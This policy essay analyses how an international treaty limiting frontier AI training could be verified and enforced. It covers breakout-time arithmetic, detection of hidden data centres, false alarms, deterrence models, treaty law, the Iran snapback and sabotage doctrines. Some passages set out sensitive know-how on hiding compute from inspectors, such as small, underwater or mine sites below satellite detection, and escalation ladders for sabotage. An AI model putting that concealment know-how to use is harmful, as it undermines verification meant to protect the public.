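As with uranium, the last steps may go fastest, because capable models help researchers build better ones. So a model could be safe to use but too capable to permit, because it would shorten breakout time too much. The parties could lengthen breakout time by deleting the weights of their best models, but a cheat could still start from the best model that anyone can download.

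The comparison with nuclear breakout is weakest on measurement. Inspectors can weigh a country's uranium, count its centrifuges and calculate how long it would take to enrich enough for a bomb. But nobody knows how much compute would give a country a decisive advantage in AI, so any estimate of breakout time for AI depends on a guess about that amount.

### A worked example

Suppose breakout takes a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second, about 40 per cent of an Nvidia H100's rated speed. A hidden site would need about four years with 10,000 chips, or about 145 days with 100,000.

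Suppose also that the other parties have a 10 per cent chance of discovering either project in any month. The small project has to stay hidden for more than 47 months, and its chance of doing so is 0.9 multiplied by itself about 47 times, or less than 1 per cent. The large one has to stay hidden for less than five months, so the other parties have only a 39 per cent chance of catching it.

In the two-country game described earlier, inspectors had to catch one third of violations in time when winning alone was worth 4, and seven ninths when it was worth 10. The small project's chance of being caught in time is below both thresholds. The large project's chance is just high enough to deter a government that values winning at 4, but not one that values it at 10. To deter the second government, the monthly chance of discovery would have to rise from 10 to 27 per cent.

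Even the first government might cheat if the others were slow to act. If the others needed two months to confirm a discovery and resume their own development, they would have to find the large project within about its first 83 days, and the chance of that is only 25 per cent.

A government that began from full compliance would also have to obtain the chips and build the site. If that took a year and the monthly risk of discovery were the same, the others would catch the large project 83 per cent of the time. A government that hides its chips before the treaty starts is therefore the more dangerous cheat.

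A constant 10 per cent monthly chance of discovery is too simple, since larger sites are easier to see. If the monthly chance were 30 per cent for the large site and 2 per cent for the small one, the parties would catch the large project 82 per cent of the time and the small one 62 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the chance stays the same over time, but a site that has escaped notice for a year is probably well hidden. Suppose half of all projects are impossible to find and the rest have a 20 per cent chance of discovery each month. The average in the first month is still 10 per cent, but the parties would catch only half of the small projects, however long they search, and a third of the large ones.

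### What satellites can see

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists satellite images, energy monitoring, customs data and whistleblowers among the sources a government can use without permission to enter its rival's sites. Satellites can cover a whole country, and analysts can recognise data centres in the images mainly by their cooling equipment. Data centres need this equipment because chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat.

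*How to Catch a GPU*, by Barten and Raymond Koopmanschap, examines how small a site must be to escape detection. It divides enforcement into three tasks: stopping violations at monitored sites, keeping new chips from escaping control, and finding hidden chips. For each task, it looks for a breaking point, the amount of computing below which enforcement stops working.

It finds no clear breaking point for the first two tasks. If inspectors could not tell what a monitored site was doing, they could cut its power. If the parties could not keep track of new chips, they could halt production, because few factories make them. Both tasks get harder as violations require less computing, but neither becomes impossible. Finding hidden chips is different, because small sites look like ordinary buildings.

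| Chips (H100 equivalents) | Power | What a satellite can photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling towers beside a building of about 2,000 square metres, which is unusual |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that data centres can be detected down to roughly 10,000 H100 equivalents if nobody tries to conceal them. This estimate relies on one analysis by Joshua Clymer, whose image classifier found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that. The sample is too small to show that intelligence agencies would also miss sites of that size.

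They cannot rule out that active concealment could hide sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, though they think the larger size would be difficult to hide. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a government could run 100,000 H100 equivalents under the sea, but only in demanding conditions. Heat sensors would probably detect such a site only in very shallow or calm water. Satellites could probably track its construction, and maintenance visits might reveal it later. A data center in a mine would be easier to disguise during construction and much easier to maintain than one on the seabed, but it might be easier to detect once finished.

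A breaking point of 10,000 chips may be good enough today. In the worked example, a site of that size needs four years for a breakout, so the parties would not need to act quickly. But according to an estimate cited earlier, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by two thirds each year. If that continued, a project that began later would need much less time for the same breakout.

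| Hidden chips | Starting at signing | Starting after 2 years | Starting after 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 years | 4.4 years | 6 months |
| 10,000 | 4 years | 5 months | 18 days |
| 100,000 | 145 days | 16 days | 2 days |

After four years, a site too small for satellites to tell from a supermarket could reach breakout in six months. The parties could not rely on satellites for long unless algorithms improved much more slowly.

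The fewer chips a violation uses, the more chips inspectors have to check at random to detect it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a hypothetical world with 2.5 billion AI chips. If a violation used 100,000 of them, inspectors would have to examine 58,000 a year for a 90 per cent chance of detecting it. If it used 10,000, they would have to examine 580,000.

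Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare contain no measures for finding hidden chips at all.

### Power, purchases and payments

A data centre draws power steadily day and night, while most commercial buildings use less at night. Utility records can reveal that pattern, but smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines have it too, and the United States has at least 137 large cryptocurrency mines. A foreign government would also need the host country's utilities to share their records, and the host could avoid the grid by generating its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the demand of 100,000 H100 chips at about 130 megawatts, which is within the range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers.

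Purchases can also reveal a hidden site. It needs transformers, cooling equipment and network switches as well as chips, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests asking the suppliers for their records. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* reports that American prosecutors accused Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a company that was sending them on to China. It also cites a Bloomberg investigation suggesting that a Singaporean cloud company had tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had imported. Customs data and company records can evidently expose large diversions, but in the Supermicro case the servers were already on their way by the time the diversion was exposed.

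To estimate how many chips could escape such a search, Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They expect further work to trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. This figure is only a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, since most of those chips probably belong to scattered, innocent owners.

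The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic. Its scenario *Plan A* imagines an agreement between the United States and China in 2029, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports its estimate that the two could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes another of its estimates, for a Chinese effort to divert chips that began a year before the deal. If the United States carried out the group's policies competently, China could still obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without leaving unambiguous evidence. (This is an 80 per cent confidence interval, so the group gives a one in five chance to something outside it.)

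Those shares of the 20 million H100 equivalents that existed at the end of 2025 would be 20,000 and 280,000. The smaller stock would take two years to complete the run in the worked example, and the larger one 52 days. If the parties had a 10 per cent chance of discovering a project each month, they would catch the first project before it finished 92 per cent of the time, and the second only 16 per cent. The forecasts therefore vary too widely for drafters to judge whether detection would deter cheating.

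### Spies and whistleblowers

Intelligence agencies have found some hidden weapons projects before they were complete. Syria began building a secret nuclear reactor in about 2001. American and Israeli intelligence identified it in 2007, when it was nearly ready, and Israel bombed it that September. The agencies found it in time only because a reactor takes years to build and must then run for months before it yields enough plutonium for a bomb.

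Scher expects covert AI research to be harder to find than past weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are its only conspicuous inputs and research needs relatively few of them. Intercepting communications may not help much, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the site, and the operator can disconnect the site from the internet. Scher therefore suggests finding projects through the people involved. Agencies could watch for unusual hiring, interview researchers and those close to them, or run sting operations in which undercover officers offer work on an illegal project.

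Whistleblowers can report what satellites cannot photograph, but they usually suffer for it. Beri and Baker (2026) studied 30 cases and found that between 57 and 67 per cent of the whistleblowers faced retaliation. Only 13 per cent reported anonymously. The sample includes only people who spoke up, so we cannot tell from it how many others in similar positions kept quiet. A Chinese or American engineer who reported a secret military project would also risk prison.

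Large projects are more likely to be reported by an insider. Suppose each insider has a one in a thousand chance of reporting the project in any month. The chance that at least one reports it that month is then 39 per cent with 500 insiders and 5 per cent with 50. A treaty could make each insider more likely to report by offering secure channels, rewards and asylum, but the host would try to make reporting less likely by choosing loyal staff and telling most of them very little.

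### False alarms

The more sensitive a search is, the more innocent sites it flags. Researchers estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, which is probably an undercount. Suppose analysts screen 1,000 sites of that size, one of which hides a forbidden project. If their method catches 90 per cent of hidden projects and wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent sites, it will flag about ten innocent sites, and each flagged site will have only about an 8 per cent chance of hiding the project. These results are a useful start if inspectors can visit every flagged site, but a flag alone is a very poor reason to abandon a treaty.

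A visit can take too long to arrange. In August 1998 the press reported American suspicions that North Korea was building a nuclear facility under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. The two governments negotiated for months, the United States promised aid, and American inspectors went in the following May. They found unfinished, empty tunnels. The nine months between the press report and the visit were almost twice as long as the large site in the worked example needed for its training run.

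False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a country that expects to lose the treaty's benefits anyway has less reason to comply. In the two-country game, suppose f is the probability that a false accusation against an honest country restarts the race. Complying is then worth 3 − 2f instead of 3, and the required chance of detection rises from one third to (1 + 2f)/3. If f is 30 per cent, the parties must catch 53 per cent of violations in time.

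If the parties treated every alarm as proof of cheating, a 1 per cent monthly risk of a false alarm would give the treaty a 70 per cent chance of collapsing by mistake within ten years. They could reduce that risk by requiring two independent signs, such as a suspicious heat image and a gap in the customs records, before anyone suspended the limits. But waiting for the second sign delays their response, which is more dangerous when the breakout time is short.

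### How growing computing power shortens the warning

*Agreements Have a Clock*, a November 2026 paper by the economist Li Gan, calculates how this warning time shrinks if both countries keep adding chips during a long pause. In its scenario, a leading country and a follower six months behind it both stop developing more capable AI but continue safety research. Catching up in secret would at first take the follower a year, twice its lag, because about four fifths of its initial progress comes from absorbing the leader's advances, and there is less to absorb as the gap closes.

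Gan assumes that computing power takes a year to quadruple and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. The follower therefore becomes more dangerous without getting closer to the leader in visible capability.

In the game, the leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses it. If the follower accepts, both countries pay for the monitoring, and each then chooses whether to comply or secretly advance. If monitoring exposes one country's cheating in time, the other can resume the race.

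Gan assumes that survival is worth 1 and control over the future is worth 4. The two countries share control equally unless one breaks out by advancing alone and takes all of it. The assumed risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each country's payoff is therefore 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5. By the same method, a country gets 3.2 if it breaks out, 1.0 if both advance and 0.6 if it pauses while the other breaks out.

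With these payoffs, the formula from the earlier game gives a required detection chance of 0.7/2.2, or 32 per cent. That chance stays the same throughout the pause, but the time available to detect a cheat shrinks. At the start, monitoring that took an average of 31 months to expose a cheat would be enough, since many discoveries would come sooner than the average. After two years, the average has to fall to 15 months, and the cost of monitoring doubles.

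| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Average months to discovery needed for deterrence | Value of the treaty after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 27 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 | 0.70 |

An open race is worth 1.0, so after 18.9 months both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring.

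Other assumptions move the date a long way:

- If monitoring costs half as much, the treaty can last at least 31.8 months. If it costs twice as much, the treaty cannot start.
- If computing power doubles every three months, the treaty lasts 10.9 months.
- If both countries commit to equal safety research and can verify it, cooperation becomes safer and the treaty lasts 25.5 months.
- If the countries are equally capable and a 12-month lead is decisive, the treaty lasts 12.4 months. If a six-month lead is decisive, it cannot start.

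Gan does not present these dates as forecasts, and the payoffs are illustrative. In the model, monitoring never produces a false alarm and costs only money, although governments may care more about the secrets it exposes. The leader also loses in the model once the follower overtakes it, yet in Gan's simulation a leader that observed a full 36-month pause would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

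The results also depend on how dangerous governments think a race would be. In the scenario behind the simulation, an open race leads to catastrophe 80 per cent of the time, twice the risk assumed in the game. A leader that believed this would rather let a cheat win than resume the race, so its threat to resume would not be credible. Six months of safety research would lower the risk enough to make the threat credible, but the treaty could then hold only until month 10.4.

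Deterring cheating is also much easier than stopping it. At the minimum level of monitoring, a government that cheats anyway succeeds 68 per cent of the time. To cut that to 10 per cent from the start of the pause, each country would have to spend about 5.2 on monitoring, more than three times what it gains from cooperating.

The mechanism is more convincing than any of the dates, and it gives drafters a reason to avoid fixed deadlines for detection. A system that exposes every cheat within ten months would be fast enough at the start of Gan's pause but too slow a year later, when the follower needs only 8.6 months to catch up. The parties could tighten the standard each year or stop adding chips. They would also benefit from deciding in advance how to respond to a discovery. In Gan's main example, a one-month delay in resuming development after a discovery shortens the treaty from 18.9 months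 to 14.8, and a two-month delay shortens it to 10.9.

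## Answering violations and withdrawals

A government that catches a rival cheating can turn first to the law of treaties. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, as published by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1980), lets other parties suspend or end their obligations after a *material breach*. A breach is material if a party rejects the treaty without legal grounds or violates a provision essential to its purpose. A secret training run far above the limit would qualify, but a chip declaration filed a week late would not.

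If one party to a two-party treaty breaches it, the other can suspend or end all or part of it. If there are more than two parties, the others can do so by unanimous agreement. A country that the breach specially affects can also suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any party can suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position. Lawyers usually cite disarmament treaties as the example of this last case, and an AI treaty would probably be another.

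The Convention's procedure is slow. A party must notify the others and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months. If anyone objects, the parties have 12 months to settle the dispute. After that, any of them can take it to a conciliation commission, which has another 12 months to issue a nonbinding report. The 100,000-chip project in the earlier example would finish in less than five months. An AI treaty would therefore need its own rules for answering a breach, which the Convention allows.

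Releasing the other countries from the limits is also a weak punishment. *Response to Professors Meyer, Ohlin and Lorite Escorihuela*, part of an exchange between international lawyers, accepts that reciprocity can enforce a rule only if injured countries can aim their own non-compliance at the violator. In trade, if Brazil breaks a rule, Canada can raise tariffs on Brazilian goods alone. But a country that goes back to training dangerous models endangers itself and everyone who complied, as well as the violator. Its threat to restart the race is therefore less believable the more its government fears that race.

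### Punishing a cheat in later years

Countries that expect to deal with each other for a long time have more to lose by cheating than they do in the two-country game described so far. Game theorists model this by repeating the game, say once a year, and giving each country a weight, δ, for how much it values next year's points compared with this year's. If δ is 0.9, 10 points next year are worth as much as 9 this year.

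Suppose both countries comply until one cheats, and then race for ever. Complying is worth C every year. A cheat gets T for one year and R every year after that. Complying is at least as good when

C/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δR/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R)

This is the same fraction as in the formula for detection, because delaying a punishment weakens deterrence in the same way as making it less certain. With C at 3, T at 4 and R at 1, the weight only has to be at least one third, so nearly any government would comply. If T is 10 instead, the weight has to be at least 78 per cent.

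The formula assumes that the others notice cheating within a year. If they take k years, the cheater enjoys T for longer, and δᵏ has to reach the same fraction. For a government with a δ of 0.9, δᵏ is 0.81 for two years and 0.73 for three. When winning alone is worth 10, inspectors would still deter this government if they took two years to detect cheating, but not if they took three.

Future punishment fails if one breakout ends the game. A cheat that wins in its first year and keeps its advantage gets T every year instead of C, so cheating pays however much it cares about the future. If b is the chance that a cheat breaks out before anyone can respond, the condition becomes

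δ(1 − b) ≥ (T − C)/(T − R)

At a weight of 0.9, b can be as high as 63 per cent when T is 4, but only 14 per cent when T is 10.

Another problem, raised by the climate economist Scott Barrett, is that governments may not carry out a punishment that harms them too. Suppose the others catch a cheat and it offers to return to the treaty. Accepting is worth 3 a year to each country and racing is worth 1, so they will be tempted to accept. A country that expects them to accept can cheat, gain one point for a year and lose nothing afterwards.

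A punishment is more credible if the injured country gains from it. The treaty could require the cheat to keep to the limits for a year while the injured country exceeded them, after which both would comply again. The cheat would get 0 that year and the injured country 4, so the injured country would have no reason to waive the punishment. The cheat would gain 1 by cheating and lose 3 the next year, so a weight of one third would again be enough to deter it. But nobody should want the injured country to train a dangerous model as compensation. The cheat could instead hand over some of its chips for uses that the treaty permits.

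### Whether enforcement clauses help

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022), the review mentioned earlier, covered 224 quantitative studies and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. Outside trade and finance, the only design choice that seemed likely to help was an enforcement mechanism, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from the treaty's bodies.

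*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, adds that mechanisms for complaints, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results. This is weak evidence against a treaty built on inspections, because the review covered only treaties between more than two countries. It left out the US–Soviet and US–Russian agreements, which had some of the most intrusive inspections in arms control. The results of committees that read countries' annual reports are also a poor guide to what inspectors at a data centre would achieve.

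The review also found that treaties negotiated by larger groups tended to have smaller effects, perhaps because negotiators weaken the text until everyone can accept it. This favours letting a few powers settle the main terms. The review's evidence on enforcement needs some adapting for an AI treaty, because expulsion as a penalty would free the violator from the limits.

### Choosing a response

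The table uses the two-country game to show how the response affects the inspections a treaty needs. The values in the second column are invented, and the percentages follow from them.

| Response to a cheat caught in time | Value to the cheat | Violations to catch if winning is worth 4 | If winning is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to correct the breach, with no penalty | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| The others relax their limits to match | 2 | 50% | 88% |
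| The race resumes | 1 | 33% | 78% |
| The race resumes and the cheat loses chips and trade | 0 | 25% | 70% |
| Sabotage or force destroys the project | −2 | 17% | 58% |

A correction period suits honest mistakes, such as a warehouse of chips that an owner forgot to register. If it also covered deliberate violations, a country caught cheating would face no penalty. The parties could therefore offer it only if the breach had brought no advantage, and require the country to switch off the chips at once and delete anything it had trained. A month to comply would be far too long for a project that needs only five months.

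Relaxing the limits to match a violation, as the escalator clause in the naval treaties allowed, removes the violator's lead while keeping the rest of the treaty in place. The threat to do this is credible because the injured countries gain from carrying it out. But relaxing the limits also leaves every country with more dangerous models than before, so the parties should make the relaxation temporary and set its size in advance.

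Taking away chips hurts a country that cheats without adding to the danger. The quickest method would be a remote switch. Scher and colleagues mention that American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centres to permanently disable the other side's chips. Alternatively, new chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep running. Export bans are much slower because they affect only new chips. However, a government could use a switch in an unrelated crisis, or a hacker could trigger it. An approval that lapses after a few weeks would give both sides time to correct a mistake.

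Countries may also hesitate to cut off trade because they would lose sales. If a country thinking of cheating saw only a 50 per cent chance that others would cut off trade, the value to it of being caught would be 0.5 instead of 0, and inspectors would have to catch 29 per cent of violations instead of 25 per cent. Making sanctions automatic is a way to remove that doubt.

### How sanctions on Iran snapped back

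The 2015 Iran nuclear deal included an automatic penalty known as "snapback". UN Security Council Resolution 2231 ended earlier sanctions on Iran, but any country in the deal could notify the Council that Iran was seriously failing to comply. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a new resolution to keep them lifted. Any of the five permanent members could veto that resolution, so a single veto was enough to bring the sanctions back. Russia or China could normally veto sanctions on Iran, but neither could use its veto to stop snapback.

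Britain, France and Germany sent the notice on 28 August 2025, less than two months before the clause was due to expire, according to the Arms Control Association's *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran*. The United Nations' *10,001st Meeting* records that on 19 September four members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, nine voted against and two abstained, so the proposal failed without anyone needing a veto. A week later the Council also rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions by six months, as The Jerusalem Post's *UN reinstates arms embargo, other sanctions on Iran* (2025) reported. The measures that returned on 27 September included an arms embargo, asset freezes, travel bans and restrictions on missile development, according to Massoud's *UN Security Council votes to reimpose 'snapback' sanctions on Iran* (2025).

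The process took exactly as long as the resolution specified, but no one started it until six years after Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019. By then, Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites, in June 2025. An automatic penalty still needs a government willing to trigger it, and that government may prefer to keep negotiating.

The procedure did not settle whether the sanctions were lawful. Iran argued that the Europeans had effectively abandoned the deal themselves and had skipped steps in its dispute procedure, according to bne IntelliNews' *EU and UK reimpose nuclear sanctions on Iran following snapback mechanism activation*. Russia and China also denied that the Europeans had the right to use the clause. China's position matters because it buys most of Iran's exported oil, and sanctions do little if the target's main customer considers them void. Iran responded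 by moving to suspend a cooperation agreement with nuclear inspectors (Arms Control Association, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*), so the penalty for hiding nuclear work made that work harder to monitor.

An AI treaty could make chip licences and trade privileges lapse in the same way unless the parties voted to continue them. Drafters would have to specify who could start the process. In August 2020 the United States, which had left the Iran deal two years earlier, tried to use snapback, and 13 of the UN Security Council's 15 members objected. Allowing only compliant parties to start the process would prevent this, but a country accused of cheating would probably accuse its accuser of cheating too.

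### Protective actions

The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute authorises force. If there is credible evidence that anyone is building superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or is about to, any party may take "protective actions", which range from cyberattacks and the seizure of chips to military strikes on data centres. These actions must be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, a party must first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council.

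The party that acts has to publish its reasons, name its targets and say what would make it stop. It must not use the operation to annex territory or change a regime, and it must stop once the threat is gone. The other parties promise not to retaliate. Countries outside the treaty, including those that have left it, can be targets too.

Scher and his co-authors argue that governments would consider such attacks anyway, and that spelling out the rules strengthens deterrence and limits abuse. They cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges, and the strikes of June 2025. Their legal argument, which is weaker, relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That right applies "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers would deny that training a model is an armed attack or the start of one. The Charter also prevails over other treaties, so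 the parties could not agree to permit what it forbids. A party might be said to have consented in advance to action on its own territory, but this argument would not cover a country that never joined.

The promise not to retaliate is also hard to believe, since it would bind a government whose data centre had just been bombed. The executive council reviews each action afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block any finding against itself if it had carried out the attack.

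### Deterrence by sabotage

The threat of sabotage could deter a bid for dominance through AI even without a treaty, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival close to dominance would expect either defeat or, if the rival lost control of its AI, disaster. It would therefore sabotage the rival's project, and because every state can foresee this, none should try.

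One proposal describes an escalation ladder that starts with spying and covert sabotage, such as insiders tampering with a training run, moves to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and ends with physical attacks. To keep a conflict from spreading, it suggests that states make this ladder clear to each other, build large data centres away from cities and let rivals see more of what goes on inside.

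Critics, including analysts at the RAND research institute, object that the nuclear analogy is misleading. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an obvious attack, whereas sabotage has to come before the harm, while the evidence is still uncertain and the rival can claim to be running an ordinary project. Sabotage may only delay the project, since the developer can keep copies of the model elsewhere and its researchers still know how to train it. Fear of sabotage could also lead states to bury their data centres or spread them out, which would make a treaty harder to verify. An attack on the territory of a nuclear power might also start the war that deterrence was supposed to prevent.

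Defenders, including Hendrycks, answer that deterrence does not require certainty, because a government may hold back if it thinks sabotage is fairly likely. They add that AI companies are poor at keeping secrets, and that states can agree on warning signs, such as AI systems that carry out AI research with almost no human involvement. The risk of escalation also gives both sides a reason to avoid a confrontation.

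These replies are stronger for a very large project than for a small hidden one, because saboteurs have to know where to look. A treaty would supply inspections and an agreed limit, so a rival would have less need to guess whether a project had gone too far. Sabotage could then back up the treaty if milder responses failed. But a threat to attack would be a poor substitute for inspections, because a government that cannot tell what its rival is doing may strike a site that is within the limit or miss one that exceeds it.

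### Who decides that a country has cheated

Under the Institute's draft, a country that suspects another can ask for an explanation. The accused must acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer within five days. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the accuser can ask the executive council for a challenge inspection, and the accused must open the site within 24 hours of the council's approval. But approval takes consensus, so the United States and China can each block an inspection of their own sites. The accused country also has a say in choosing the inspectors, and could block a finding that it had broken the treaty.

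The Security Council has the same weakness, because the two countries closest to superintelligence have a veto there too. These procedures could work against a smaller power, but they would fail against those two.

Drafters could bar the accused government from voting, but on a two-member council the accuser would then decide alone. They could also separate the facts from the response. A panel with members from several countries would report within, say, ten days on whether a violation had occurred, and governments would then choose among the responses the treaty listed for that type of breach. Each side would suspect the other of putting pressure on the panel, but a government that acted against the panel's findings would find it harder to win support.

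The parties also need an interim response while the panel is working. The Institute's draft requires chips to be switched off whenever its technical body cannot confirm their compliance. A treaty could apply the same rule automatically to a site under suspicion. An honest country would lose a few days of computing and could end the loss by letting inspectors in. A shutdown needs much less evidence than sanctions do because it is easy to reverse.

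Force cannot be reversed, yet a frightened government might use it on weak evidence. Suppose it rates the harm from a rival's breakout at 100 and the harm from a war at 60. It thinks a strike has a 70 per cent chance of stopping a real project and a 20 per cent chance of starting a war. If p is the chance that the site hides a project, the strike prevents 70p of harm on average and causes 12, so it seems worthwhile once p exceeds 17 per cent, even though a site just above that threshold most likely hides no project.

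In the earlier screening example, a site that one method flagged had about an 8 per cent chance of hiding a project. A second, equally reliable and fully independent sign would raise that chance to 89 per cent. This is a strong reason to require independent evidence before any attack, although signs from the same intelligence agency are rarely independent.

A disputed accusation can end a treaty even without an attack. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Russia denied it and accused the United States of violations too. No neutral body could rule on the dispute, and the treaty's routine inspections had ended in 2001. The United States withdrew in 2019, and in 2025 Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by its self-imposed limits on such missiles.

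### Leaving lawfully

A government that wants to build forbidden AI does not have to cheat if it can leave the treaty. Under the Vienna Convention, countries can leave a treaty as its text allows or with every party's consent. If the treaty has no withdrawal clause, they generally cannot leave unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies that they can, in which case they must give at least 12 months' notice.

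Article 55 of the Convention is dangerous for a conditional treaty because, by default, a treaty does not end merely because it has fewer parties than it needed to enter into force. If an AI treaty started only once the United States and China had ratified it, and the United States later left, China and the rest could remain bound. Drafters who want the participation condition to protect countries throughout the treaty's life must include a clause saying that the limits lapse, or that the remaining parties may suspend them, if either country leaves.

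North Korea was already violating the Non-Proliferation Treaty when it used the treaty's withdrawal clause to leave. The clause lets a country withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, after inspectors had asked to see suspected nuclear waste sites, and suspended the notice a day before the withdrawal took effect. In January 2003 it revived the notice and claimed that only one day remained. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

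The other parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have never agreed on whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid, although Finke writes that the United Nations does not recognise it as legitimate. The dispute made little practical difference. The Security Council imposed sanctions after North Korea's 2006 nuclear test, which shows that leaving a treaty does not protect a country from punishment, but North Korea kept its weapons.

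The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in a more orderly way. It had signed the treaty with the Soviet Union in 1972 to limit defences against long-range missiles. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice, arguing that the country needed protection from terrorists and hostile states. Russia called the decision a mistake, and when the treaty ended in June 2002, Russia declared itself no longer bound by another arms treaty, START II. The United States began building interceptor silos in Alaska within days of the treaty's end but did not install the first interceptor until July 2004, so Russia had more than two and a half years' notice before the first new weapon was in place.

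| Treaty or proposal | Notice before leaving |
|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days |
| Finke's recommendation for AI | 4 months |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months |
| Outer Space Treaty | 1 year |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | 12 months |

### How much notice an AI treaty needs

A country that left an AI treaty could act much faster because it could openly use all its declared chips. In the earlier example, a dangerous model took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A million chips of the same speed could finish that training in about 15 days, so other countries would have little warning beyond the notice period.

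The notice period therefore has to be nearly as long as the others need to prepare. Finke bases his four-month notice period on a scenario in which a country outside the treaty has bought enough chips to match the leaders and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a party that gave notice when it learned of the project could be free of the limits by the time the data centre was finished. He adds that four months is shorter than the notice period in most of the 86 international agreements in an earlier survey.

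Four months' notice may be too short to protect the countries that stay in the treaty. Suppose a rival of the departing country needs 12 months to build the data centres for a large training run. With four months' notice and a 15-day run, the departing country would have its model about seven and a half months before the rival could start training. With 12 months' notice, the rival's data centres would be ready before the departing country finished its run. The longer notice works only if inspectors stay and the limits on training remain in force until it expires.

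Under the draft treaty by Scher and his co-authors, a departing country must give up or destroy its large clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips during the 12-month withdrawal period. Afterwards it remains subject to protective actions. The draft also allows limits on chip production, so that no country can stockpile chips before it leaves. Scher and his co-authors acknowledge that these exit terms go beyond what they readily found in past treaties. The United States, which has the most chips, would have the most to surrender and so the most reason to refuse. A government that had decided to leave might also keep its chips, as North Korea kept its plutonium. A technical lock controlled by several countries would be harder to ignore than a promise to hand over the chips.

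A long notice period also has a drawback. If inspectors found that an outsider was five months from breakout, a government that had to wait 12 months to respond would probably break the treaty instead. Drafters can avoid this by requiring a year's notice from a country that simply changes its mind, while adding a reciprocity condition that lets the parties exceed the limits within days once a panel confirms that someone else has done so.

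## Getting from pledges and talks to a signed treaty

By late November 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither had committed to any limit on training powerful models.

### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start government talks on AI. Expectations for the talks were low. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, thought the first meeting might settle basic terms, such as what defines a frontier model.

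After the two leaders met in Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. China's foreign ministry confirmed both measures, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. A treaty would need a single definition of what it limits, but the two governments' accounts differ on what to call the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence", while the ministry said only that China "respects the US side's wording".

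In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and warned that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, officials still had to settle the details of the incident channel, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

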